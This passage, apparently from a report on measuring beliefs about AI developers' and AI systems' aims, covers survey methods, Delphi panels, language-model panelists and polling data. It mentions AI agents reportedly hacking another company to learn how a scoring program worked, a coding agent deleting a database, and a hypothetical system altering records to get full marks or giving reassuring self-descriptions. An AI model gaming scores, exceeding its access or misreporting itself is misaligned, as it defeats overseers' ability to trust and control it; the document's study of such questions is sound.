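The median is even less helpful here. With ten people in each camp, it is also 50%, but one more respondent would move it to 10% or 90%. When the answers form two clusters, the official should publish the whole distribution and explain what each camp believes about the company. She can then look for events that the camps predict differently.

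### Letting people discuss before they answer again

The official can't learn from a formula why one adviser said 60%, so she has to ask the advisers to explain their estimates. That adviser may have counted a late safety report as a broken promise. If the adviser lowers their estimate to 15% once she has explained the question, the mean falls from 20.2% to 11.2%. But the adviser may instead have seen minutes in which the board agreed to ignore the promise, in which case the other four should raise their estimates.

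Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, in which experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a famous professor. One variant, the policy Delphi, is used to identify lasting disagreements instead of building agreement, so it may suit disputes about motives better.

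The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Each of the official's advisers would first study the evidence about Northmere alone and give a private estimate. They would then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each would then give a second private estimate, and the official would combine the second estimates mathematically. The advisers don't have to agree, so a well-informed dissenter can keep their answer.

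*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate the harm AI could do through cyberattacks. It breaks the risk into the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, the chance that each tactic in an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The first two depend on what attackers want as well as what they can do. For each factor, experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer fits a probability distribution to each set of answers, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value from every distribution to produce a range of possible losses.

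The simulation carries people's uncertainty through to the final estimate, but the official should make sure each draw uses a single person's answers throughout. If a draw combined one respondent's estimate of the chance of a hostile aim with another's estimate of the chance of serious harm, the simulation could repeat the earlier mistake of multiplying averages, which gave a risk of 20% when each person's own answers implied 8%.

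Murray and colleagues intend their method to apply to loss of control as well, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. It would need much more work before anyone could use it to estimate what a developer's leaders want.

### The MIT Delphi study

A team led from MIT ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 and published it as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the study can't show how insiders see their own leaders.

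The experts considered 24 risks over five years. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* explains that they divided 100 points among five levels of harm under each of two scenarios, and that the published figures are averages across experts. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

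| Risk | Experts in that field | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

(The 17% comes from adding the reported fall of 8 percentage points to the final 9%.)

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including power centralisation.

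Neither of the two middle rows gives the probability that a developer or AI system has a particular aim. Power could end up with a few developers because their leaders sought it or because large companies can afford the most computing power. One expert attributed this concentration to the companies building AI often being best placed to profit from it, which can happen without anyone planning it. The figure for AI pursuing its own goals depends on both what AI aims to do and what it can do, as does any estimate of catastrophe.

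The experts also disagreed about what a goal is. One thought that AI tools aren't yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another counted a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while working through its own checklist, because the agent was pursuing a subtask that conflicted with what people wanted. The average of 9% includes both kinds of answer. The discussion step in IDEA should catch this problem, but three rounds of written comments did not resolve it.

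The averages also hide how much the experts disagreed. If 72 of the 80 experts on power centralisation said 10% and eight said 90%, the mean would be 18% and the median 10%. The study's 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how widely these experts disagreed. The researchers say the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and list misaligned AI and power centralisation among the risks with more disagreement.

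A second summary figure, the severity score, loses even more information. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates it from each set of probabilities by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5 and taking their probability-weighted average. An expert who gives negligible harm and catastrophe a 50% chance each gets a score of 3. So does an expert who is certain of "substantial" harm, which in lives means between 1 and 99 deaths.

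The main results don't show how far answers moved between rounds. In the comments, one expert described updating their scores on competitive dynamics after reading what others had written, while another kept their second-round answer on environmental harm. The survey form filled in people's earlier answers, which saved time but may have made it easier to leave them unchanged. Comparing the averages from each round wouldn't show how much people changed their answers either, because 58 people did not complete all three rounds. If the least worried left, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. The official should report the typical change among people who answered every round.

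On the public summary page for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that 18 of the risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. The paper more carefully describes the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not of how often such outcomes occur. It also warns that its panelists are risk specialists with no forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The results are good data about this panel but weaker evidence about developers or AI systems.

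### Language models as panelists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and experts may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing both the experts and the facilitator with language models. Five copies of a model each played a different kind of expert, such as a specialist in one branch of cybersecurity, and another acted as facilitator.

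The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. Each panel saw how well AI agents had done on a set of hacking tasks and predicted the success rate of an agent they had left out. Panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Guessing the mean of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models' estimates also agreed with those of human panels on most quantities in three earlier studies, two on cybersecurity and one on rising sea levels.

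However, most of the models' accuracy came from knowing which agent was involved. When the researchers hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual results on the CyberGym benchmark fell from 0.92 to −0.40. A model's training data may include a great deal about a famous AI agent and nothing about Northmere's board. The models were also overconfident, since their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They differed most from human panels where every panel was least certain, such as on forecasts for the distant future. Questions about aims probably belong in that group.

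Five personas of one model also share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence. In Kauk's survey of language models, answers about extinction varied much less than those researchers had given. When the question is about an AI developer, that developer may also have trained the panelist. An official who asks Claude about Anthropic's motives, or GPT about OpenAI's, can't assume the answer is disinterested. She could compare models from several companies, though all will have learned from much of the same text.

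Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may do better. The most convincing use for simulated panels is preparing for human ones. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap between the models' estimates and the human experts' to an ambiguity in the question, and the gap closed when they reworded it for the models. The official could look for such ambiguities before she pays anyone to answer. She could also give a model the same question with and without a piece of evidence to see whether its estimate changes. She would still have to ask Northmere's staff to find out what they believe.

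### Taking the uncertainty into the decision

Suppose the contract would save the official's department $3 million if Northmere keeps its promise and cost $17 million if it doesn't. She should sign if the probability of a broken promise is below 3/20, or 15%. With the mean of 20.2%, she expects to lose about $1 million by signing. With the median she expects to gain $1 million, and with the geometric mean of the odds, about $0.8 million.

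Reporting only one of these figures would settle her decision without disclosing that it depended on the pooling rule. Jackson and colleagues note that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually leave such uncertainty and disagreement implicit, in a narrative or a set of scenarios. Her report should list all five answers, the result of each pooling rule, and the 15% threshold, so that a reader can see that the choice of rule matters here. If every rule had given less than 10%, she could have mentioned the differences in a footnote.

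She may be able to change the contract instead of arguing about which rule is correct. Suppose regular independent audits would cost $0.5 million and cut the loss from a broken promise to $7 million. The department then gains $2.5 million if Northmere keeps its word and loses $7.5 million if it doesn't, which raises the threshold to 25%. Signing is now the better choice under all three pooled figures.

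The official should still compare subgroups. Suppose the advisers who said 25% and 60% have worked with Northmere, while the other three know it only from the press. The mean is 42.5% for the first group and 5.3% for the second. Two people are too few to establish what insiders think, but their average is well above even the new threshold. She should ask them what they saw before she signs.

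## What surveys show about how people read AI developers' aims

Northmere is invented, but pollsters have asked thousands of people about real AI developers. CBS News (2026) and the polling company YouGov came closest to asking about aims when they asked 2,064 American adults on May 13–15, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" People answered yes or no to each of four endings.

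| Share answering yes | All | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 76% | 68% | 68% |

The question is about what companies are trying to do, and some respondents clearly distinguished that from what will happen. In the same poll, 78% thought companies were trying to replace workers and 65% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, so at least 13% believed companies had this aim without expecting fewer jobs. They may think the companies will fail, or that new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

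CBS News (2026) called gaining power and replacing workers "top motives" in its article on the poll, but respondents did not rank the motives. The average respondent said yes to nearly three of the four, and at least 49% said yes to both power and science. Someone who thinks a company mainly wants to cure cancer but would also enjoy the power would give the same two answers as someone who thinks the cures are a means to power. Science got the most yes answers among Republicans, but that group of about 600 people is too small to establish the order.

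The differences between age groups are also hard to interpret. Adults under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to say that companies want power, and also less likely to say that companies want scientific progress. Younger people may be less willing to attribute any grand purpose to companies, or older people may be more likely to say yes to any item on a list.

The list leaves out money, safety and staying ahead of rivals, so the official can't use the answers to learn which of these people think developers put first. "Replace human workers" could also describe a side effect rather than an aim. A company that sells bookkeeping software knows that some bookkeepers will lose their jobs, but it may want only the sales. Respondents had also answered a question about job losses shortly before, two questions earlier, which may have made replacing workers come to mind more easily as a motive.

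### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Other pollsters have asked about trust instead. The September edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3% of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Respondents could answer "none" because they consider the leaders dishonest or because they consider them sincere but incompetent.

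Anthropic, itself an AI developer, commissioned a much larger survey from YouGov, which questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported the following June that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. Because the same people rated every institution, general distrust can't explain why companies came last. But people can believe that a company means well and still object to its making decisions that affect everyone.

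Anthropic had an interest in the result. The 15% figure is unflattering to AI companies, but it supports the mandatory safety testing that Anthropic was proposing, which the announcement mentions. The official needn't doubt the figure itself, since Anthropic published the survey's method, but she should remember that Anthropic chose the questions.

The change from 15% to 24% between the two surveys doesn't show that trust rose, because they asked different questions. Anthropic asked online about companies and one kind of decision, while Quinnipiac University asked about leaders and trust in general. Other wordings can produce much higher figures. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, whose results Stanford HAI compiled, 48% of adults across 30 countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Wording probably explains only part of that difference, because people in many of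 those countries like AI more than Americans do, and the question covered any business that uses AI.

*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 2026. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. This question about conduct comes closer to measuring how people judge companies' priorities than a question about trust would, but it doesn't distinguish between indifference, negligence and loss of control.

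In the same poll, respondents thought by 73% to 23% that it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. This result measures respondents' own preferences. It doesn't show how they perceive AI companies' aims, because the poll didn't ask which of the two the companies would choose.

Most of these questions treat "AI companies" as a single group, but people view individual companies very differently. Veleonis' press release *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 1,566 registered voters on May 2–4. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average margin of 20 points. They viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Two respondents who agree about both Google and Meta may therefore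 answer a question about "AI companies" differently if one is thinking of Google and the other of Meta.

Fifty-nine percent of the voters chose none or were unsure when asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google led with 10%, and the other seven shared 31%. The 59% combines people who distrust all eight companies with people who are unsure, and those groups would give the official very different information. Veleonis advises business leaders on public opinion, so it may win clients by persuading leaders that the public doesn't trust their companies.

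All eight executives in the survey had more critics than admirers. The margin was 3 points for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 33 for Dario Amodei, 51 for Sam Altman of OpenAI and 66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The small margin for Nadella may mean that people are divided about him, or that few know who he is.

### Whose interests, and how many people have a view

Asking whose interests AI leaders serve would measure perceived benevolence more directly than asking whether people trust them. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion article, claims that most American voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions "in society's best interests". Even this wording covers judgement as well as motive, since a well-meaning leader may misjudge what is good for society.

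For the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults on March 19–23 and asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

That last option greatly affects what the official can conclude. Without it, the "no" share could have been anywhere from 47% to 93%, depending on how the undecided 46% chose. In the CBS News poll, everyone who answered had to choose yes or no, so some of the 78% who said companies want more power may have been guessing.

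"Don't know" answers also explain most of the party gap. Among Democrats, 54% said that the people leading AI don't represent their interests, compared with 35% of Republicans. However, 56% of Republicans said they didn't know enough, compared with 42% of Democrats. Among those who took a position, about 88% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats said the people leading AI don't represent their interests.

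Knowledge of AI follows the same pattern. Of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 27% didn't know enough to judge its leaders, compared with 69% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In both groups, nearly everyone who took a position said no. Telling people more about AI might lead more of them to form an opinion without making those opinions more favorable, though people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

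### What researchers say about the industry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who know more about the technology than the public does and many of whom deal with the companies. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only a quarter would let AI companies train their models on any publicly available text or images.

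Dislike of AI can't explain these answers, because 87% of the researchers thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Working for a company also seems to have made little difference to answers about training data, since 47% of university researchers and 43% of those in industry chose explicit permission from the creators. But 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey mainly shows how people outside the industry see it.

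When the researchers wrote down their biggest worry about AI, some described motives. One wrote that AI belongs to people who are "only interested in money and power". O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 such replies into categories. Concentration of power accounted for 3.9%, development for profit for 3.2%, and the control and behaviour of big technology companies for 2.1%. Because a reply could belong to several categories, these three together cover at most about 9% of the replies, less than malicious use alone (10.6%).

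These categories only partly match aims. The reply about "profit-hungry corporations" is the example of malicious use, alongside armed forces and other "bad actors", so someone who counted only the profit category could miss replies about motive. The official would have to reread the replies and sort them into her own categories.

Pew Research Center compared experts with the public more directly, surveying 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. According to Stanford HAI, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

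Despite that wide gap, the experts and the public apparently both distrust companies, as well as government, to regulate AI. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's director of science and society research, Eileen Yam, lists this among their points of agreement. It would therefore be a mistake to infer what people think of developers from their optimism about AI. The researchers' survey and Pew's are also two years old, from before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

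### Before and after the July incidents

Quinnipiac University polls from March and September 2026 could show whether the hacking incidents that July changed people's minds, though they asked about AI and not the companies that make it. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. The margin of error was 3.3 points in March. If it was similar in September, a change would have to reach nearly 5 points to stand out from chance.

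Opinion had moved much further before the incidents. The share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. An official who saw only the figures for April 2025 and September 2026 might easily attribute that earlier rise to the hacks.

Other repeated polls are harder to use:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March 2026, and again between June 16 and July 19. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. About half the second sample had answered by June 28, so the survey could have picked up very little reaction to July's events.
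- In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Both polls came after July, and a change of 3 points could be chance.
- Opinion seems to have improved in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% in early October, and unfavourable ones fell from 51% to 45%.
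- Gallup (2026) reports that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. Its questions include one about how businesses use AI, which is a different matter from the aims of the companies that build it.

None of these repeated questions measures trust in developers or beliefs about their aims. People's opinion of OpenAI could have fallen sharply in August while their opinion of AI stayed the same. Their opinion of OpenAI could also have barely changed, if those who already had no trust in the leaders thought the hack confirmed their view.

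The Annenberg survey does offer a good method for next time. Its pollsters interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, so they could calculate how much each person had changed. When they used these individual changes instead of treating the waves as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in negative expectations narrowed from 9.6 points wide to 7.4. The survey could detect a real shift, because opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by about 12 points over the same months. To learn how the next incident affects beliefs about Northmere, the official should survey a group of people now and the same people again afterwards.

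### From shares of people to probabilities

The official can't turn any of these percentages into a probability that a developer has a particular aim. Suppose everyone in the CBS News poll said yes when they thought a motive more likely than not. The 78% who said yes to power might all have been barely over 50% sure, and the rest certain it wasn't a motive. The average probability would then be about 39%. Or the 78% might have been certain and the rest just under 50% sure, for an average of about 89%. The official might sign a contract at one of these figures and refuse at the other.

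Pollsters could easily ask people to choose between competing aims, because they already do it for politicians. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, respondents said whether Donald Trump gives higher priority to innovation or to safety in AI. Of these, 55% said innovation, 13% said safety, and 32% were not sure. The AIMS survey's question about safety and profits came close to offering such a choice for developers, but it didn't mention a lead over rivals.

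The questions about trust and motives also have no resolution date, so no later event can show who was right. The 45% with no trust in AI leaders may be judging them accurately, or they may be too cynical, like the forecasters who wrongly expected companies to hide their models' hacking scores.

The official could test this cheaply by paying for one extra question in a monthly poll, such as "How likely is it that this company will announce a delay to a new model on safety grounds in the next three months?" She would name a different developer each month and specify where the announcement must appear. After fifteen months she would have twelve outcomes, enough to reveal only large errors in calibration. But she could start to see whether people who trust AI leaders are better or worse at predicting what the companies do than people who don't.

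## What surveys show about the aims people expect AI systems to have

Many people deny that an AI system tries to do anything, so asking about its aims is more contentious than asking about a company's. Surveys have mostly avoided this dispute by asking about systems' traits, people losing control of them, or harm. The answers partly reflect the aims people expect AI systems to have, but they reflect much else too.

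### Eleven traits in 2043

Between 649 and 667 researchers answered the 2023 AI Impacts question about each of the eleven traits that at least some state-of-the-art systems might have in 2043. Grace and colleagues give figures for these five:

| Trait | Answers | What a yes implies about aims |
|---|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% likely or very likely | The system pursues goals, but perhaps only those a user set |
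| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% likely or very likely | Nothing |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise people | 69.1% likely or very likely | Little, since faults surprise people too |
| Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median "even chance" | Nothing directly, but it affects whether anyone can find out |
| Take actions to attain power | Median below "even chance" | The most, though power may be only a means |

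Power-seeking was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below an even chance. Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister trait, because it is central to an argument that AI could cause human extinction. They also stress how much respondents disagreed, since no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

The words "at least some" make it easier to answer yes, as the earlier example of 50 systems showed, but they also make a low answer hard to interpret. A respondent who gives a 25% chance that at least one of 50 systems will seek power, and treats the systems as independent, is giving each system about a 0.6% chance of doing so. Another respondent may give the same answer but expect developers to train all 50 in much the same way, so that either all of them will seek power or none will. That respondent is giving each system a 25% chance. An official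 buying a single system would want to know which the respondent meant.

The wording also doesn't specify whose goals the system is pursuing. A system that finds a cheaper route for a delivery van has found an unexpected way to achieve a goal, and so did OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a scoring program worked. On a generous reading, the attack showed that the trait had appeared 17 years before the date in the question. It is less clear whether the agents also took "actions to attain power". They gained access to other people's computers, which is a kind of power, but they seem to have sought it only for the test. AI Impacts set no rule for deciding such cases, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the trait had appeared.

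Another part of the survey asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He warns that a system could pursue an aim its makers specified badly. Of the researchers who answered, 54% thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They answered right after reading the argument, which may have made it more persuasive.

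According to Portfolio, 46% of researchers in the December 2024 wave thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% thought the same of AI making it easier to spread false information. Grace and colleagues point out that people may rate a scenario as concerning because it is probable, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers can't separate these reasons. The lower figure for badly set goals therefore doesn't show that researchers consider them unlikely.

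### Extinction and loss of control

The 2023 survey does not show how much of the danger people attribute to AI systems themselves, although it asked about both the risk from any AI advance and the risk from failing to control AI. As the section on wording explained, loss of control got the higher estimates (a median of 10%, against 5% for any AI advance), even though it is only one of the risks from AI. Subtracting its mean from the mean for any AI advance gives an impossible risk of −3.2 percentage points for all other causes, including terrorists and dictators.

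The same thing happened in 2022, when the means were 15.7% for AI advances and 20.5% for inability to control AI. Only about 150 people answered each question that year, so the gap could have been chance, but it appeared again in a much larger survey, which suggests it wasn't. No respondent in 2023 saw more than one of the questions, so nobody could notice the inconsistency.

By the December 2024 wave, the median for the general question had also reached 10%, twice its earlier value, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When people answer in round numbers, a median can jump because a few of them change their answers. For example, if 51 out of 100 people say 5% and the other 49 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

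The official could avoid the inconsistency by asking everyone for the total risk first and then having them divide it among causes, as in the example of the leaked records. A respondent who gives 15% in total might attribute 40% of that to people who misuse AI, 30% to badly specified goals, 20% to goals that nobody gave the system, and 10% to malfunction. The last three causes are all ways of losing control. Together they make up 9 percentage points, and they can't exceed the total because they are shares of it. Systems with aims of their own account for only 3 of those points, but the AI Impacts question about control would have combined all 9.

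An older survey came closer to separating misuse from other causes. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* reproduces two questions that a researcher sent in 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Both were about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, in one case because of too little technical safety research and in the other because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

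The second question is worded to exclude cases of misuse, such as a criminal whose AI does exactly what he wants. Most later polls don't exclude these cases. But the question also joins "doing" and "optimizing" with a slash, which combines two different failures. The system might crash, or it might work skilfully towards something other than what its users wanted.

Forty-four people answered. The median was 20% for the question about research and 30% for the one about what deployers intended. These figures are much higher than those of AI researchers in general, as expected, since the respondents had chosen to work on the problem. Answers also varied widely by employer. The median for the question about deployers was 70% among the five respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the survey's organiser also worked, and 26% among those from OpenAI.

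Another survey of the same field, at about the same time, asked 75 people for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse. The median answer was only 10%. The difference in who answered may explain much of the gap between the surveys, but so may the format. This survey offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal. The official can use both surveys as a record of what a few dozen specialists thought before ChatGPT, but not as evidence of a trend.

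### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked whether AI systems will have aims. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 37% agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs".

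Someone could agree with both statements if they expect most future systems to be tools and a few very advanced ones to develop drives. The second statement also combines two drives, though a system might resist being switched off without wanting to control anything else.

Field concludes that experts hold one of two world views. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that people have overstated the catastrophic risks and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

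The evidence for two camps is weaker than this suggests, because it consists of correlations between responses to different statements. Field's diagram links two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25, responses to one statement account for only about 6% of the variance in responses to the other. Correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views.

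The spread of answers also doesn't show whether the experts were divided or mostly neutral. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to the statement about tools had a standard deviation of 1.07. It would have been 2 if half the experts had chosen 1 and the other half 5, so they weren't evenly split between the two extremes. But it would be about 1 if half had chosen 2 and half 4, and also if most had chosen answers near "neutral". A chart showing how many people chose each answer would distinguish these cases.

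Average agreement that AIs will be tools was 2.57 among safety researchers, 3.09 among academics and 3.50 among people in industry. This is the order one would expect, but the safety researchers' average is not very reliable. It may come from only seven people, since all nine averages Field gives for this group are consistent with seven respondents (2.57 is 18 divided by 7). Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the project.

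Field suspects that some experts dismiss the risks because they don't know the research. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with it, 29% thought that AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only about 23 people were familiar with the idea, so the gap could easily be chance. If it is real, it might instead be because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

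Field also had participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the view that the disagreement is mainly due to missing information. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 55% of researchers attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

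This dispute affects any survey that uses the word "aim". One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If the official asked this person how likely Clerk was to want to alter payment records, the answer might be 0%. A colleague who believes that Clerk has good aims might also say 0%. The two answers would look identical in the official's data, although new evidence about Clerk's aims should affect only the colleague's.

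She can use the disagreement by asking people whether they think Clerk has aims of its own, then asking everyone to forecast what it will do in the 200 test runs. If those who say yes and those who say no make similar forecasts, the dispute doesn't affect her contract. If one group expects 80 altered records and the other expects five, the laboratory's report will show which view led to better predictions about this system.

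Researchers' opinions about policy are no substitute for such forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could want that because they fear what the systems will pursue, distrust the companies, or think society needs time to adapt.

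### What the public fears

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people and 33% about AI agents, while 12% gave no opinion. Another 2% said there would be no harm to humanity, although the interviewers had not offered that answer. More people might have given it if it had been an option.

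The question was only about which fear was greater, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of Americans have little fear of AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two polls are consistent. For example, if 60 out of 100 people worry about autonomous AI, but 27 of those worry more about human misuse, only 33 will choose autonomous AI when they have to pick one.

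The Quinnipiac choice also doesn't separate developers from systems. "Humans" could mean terrorists, governments or the leaders of AI companies, and "autonomous AI agents doing harm" could mean hostile agents or careless ones. In the same poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but that doesn't measure what aims they expect those systems to have.

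Asking whether AI will act in the public interest comes closer to measuring perceived benevolence. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 46% of Americans in August 2026 were confident that it would, about the same as in late 2024. But over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

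Both groups lived through the same two years of AI progress and incidents, so if their answers had mainly reflected what the systems did, those answers would probably have moved in the same direction. The groups may have followed different news, or they may have been answering partly about the politicians and business leaders they associate with AI. The official should therefore be cautious about treating such answers as evidence about any system, though they are good data about the public. She should also look at subgroups before reporting that opinion hasn't changed.

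People can attribute a mind to an AI system without attributing any particular aim to it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the beliefs of AI researchers and the public about whether AI will have experiences, and the two groups' estimates for 2100 are almost identical. These estimates can't stand in for a survey about AI goals, because a system might have experiences without wanting anything objectionable, or work relentlessly towards a harmful goal without experiencing anything.

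### Asking the systems themselves

The official could also ask Clerk her questions. Language models answer surveys readily, as Kauk's survey on extinction risk showed. Those models agreed with each other partly because each model's figure was the average of five runs, whereas each researcher answered once. If a model's individual answers vary by about 5 percentage points, averages of five will vary by only about 2 points.

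Kauk asked the models about AI in general, not about themselves. A model's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't show whether that model would contribute to it. The official could ask Clerk, "Would you ever alter a protected record?", but the answer may not match what Clerk does. Clerk learned to describe itself from its training, and Northmere may have trained it to give reassuring descriptions without changing its behavior.

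A system's account of itself can also depend on its instructions, as it did for the AI agents that Rilla and colleagues told to pose as people. An official who interviews Clerk through Northmere's product can't see every instruction it has received. She would have to run the interview several times under instructions she controls and check whether the answers change.

Clerk's statements are more useful when she can compare them with what it does. She can ask it the same question she asks her human respondents, which is in how many of 200 test runs it will alter a record to get full marks. If it says two and then alters one in 80 of the runs, she has learned not to rely on its assurances. This doesn't show that it lied, because it may have had no way of knowing what it would do.

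She can test whether Clerk predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does by having Clerk and another company's model forecast what Clerk will do in twenty different situations, using the same descriptions. If Clerk's forecasts are wrong by 12 percentage points on average and the other model's by 11, Clerk's account of itself adds nothing to what an outsider could guess. If Clerk's are wrong by only 3, she has some reason to trust its forecasts about situations she can't test.

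Comparing a system's stated beliefs with its choices takes more care. Suppose approving a forged invoice costs the department $900 and delaying a genuine one costs $100. Clerk should then delay any invoice that has more than a 10% chance of being forged. It says that a certain invoice has a 30% chance, but approves it anyway. The official can raise the cost of approving a forgery until Clerk's choice changes. If it starts to delay the invoice only when that cost reaches $1,900, it is acting as if the chance were

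100 / (100 + 1,900) = 5%.

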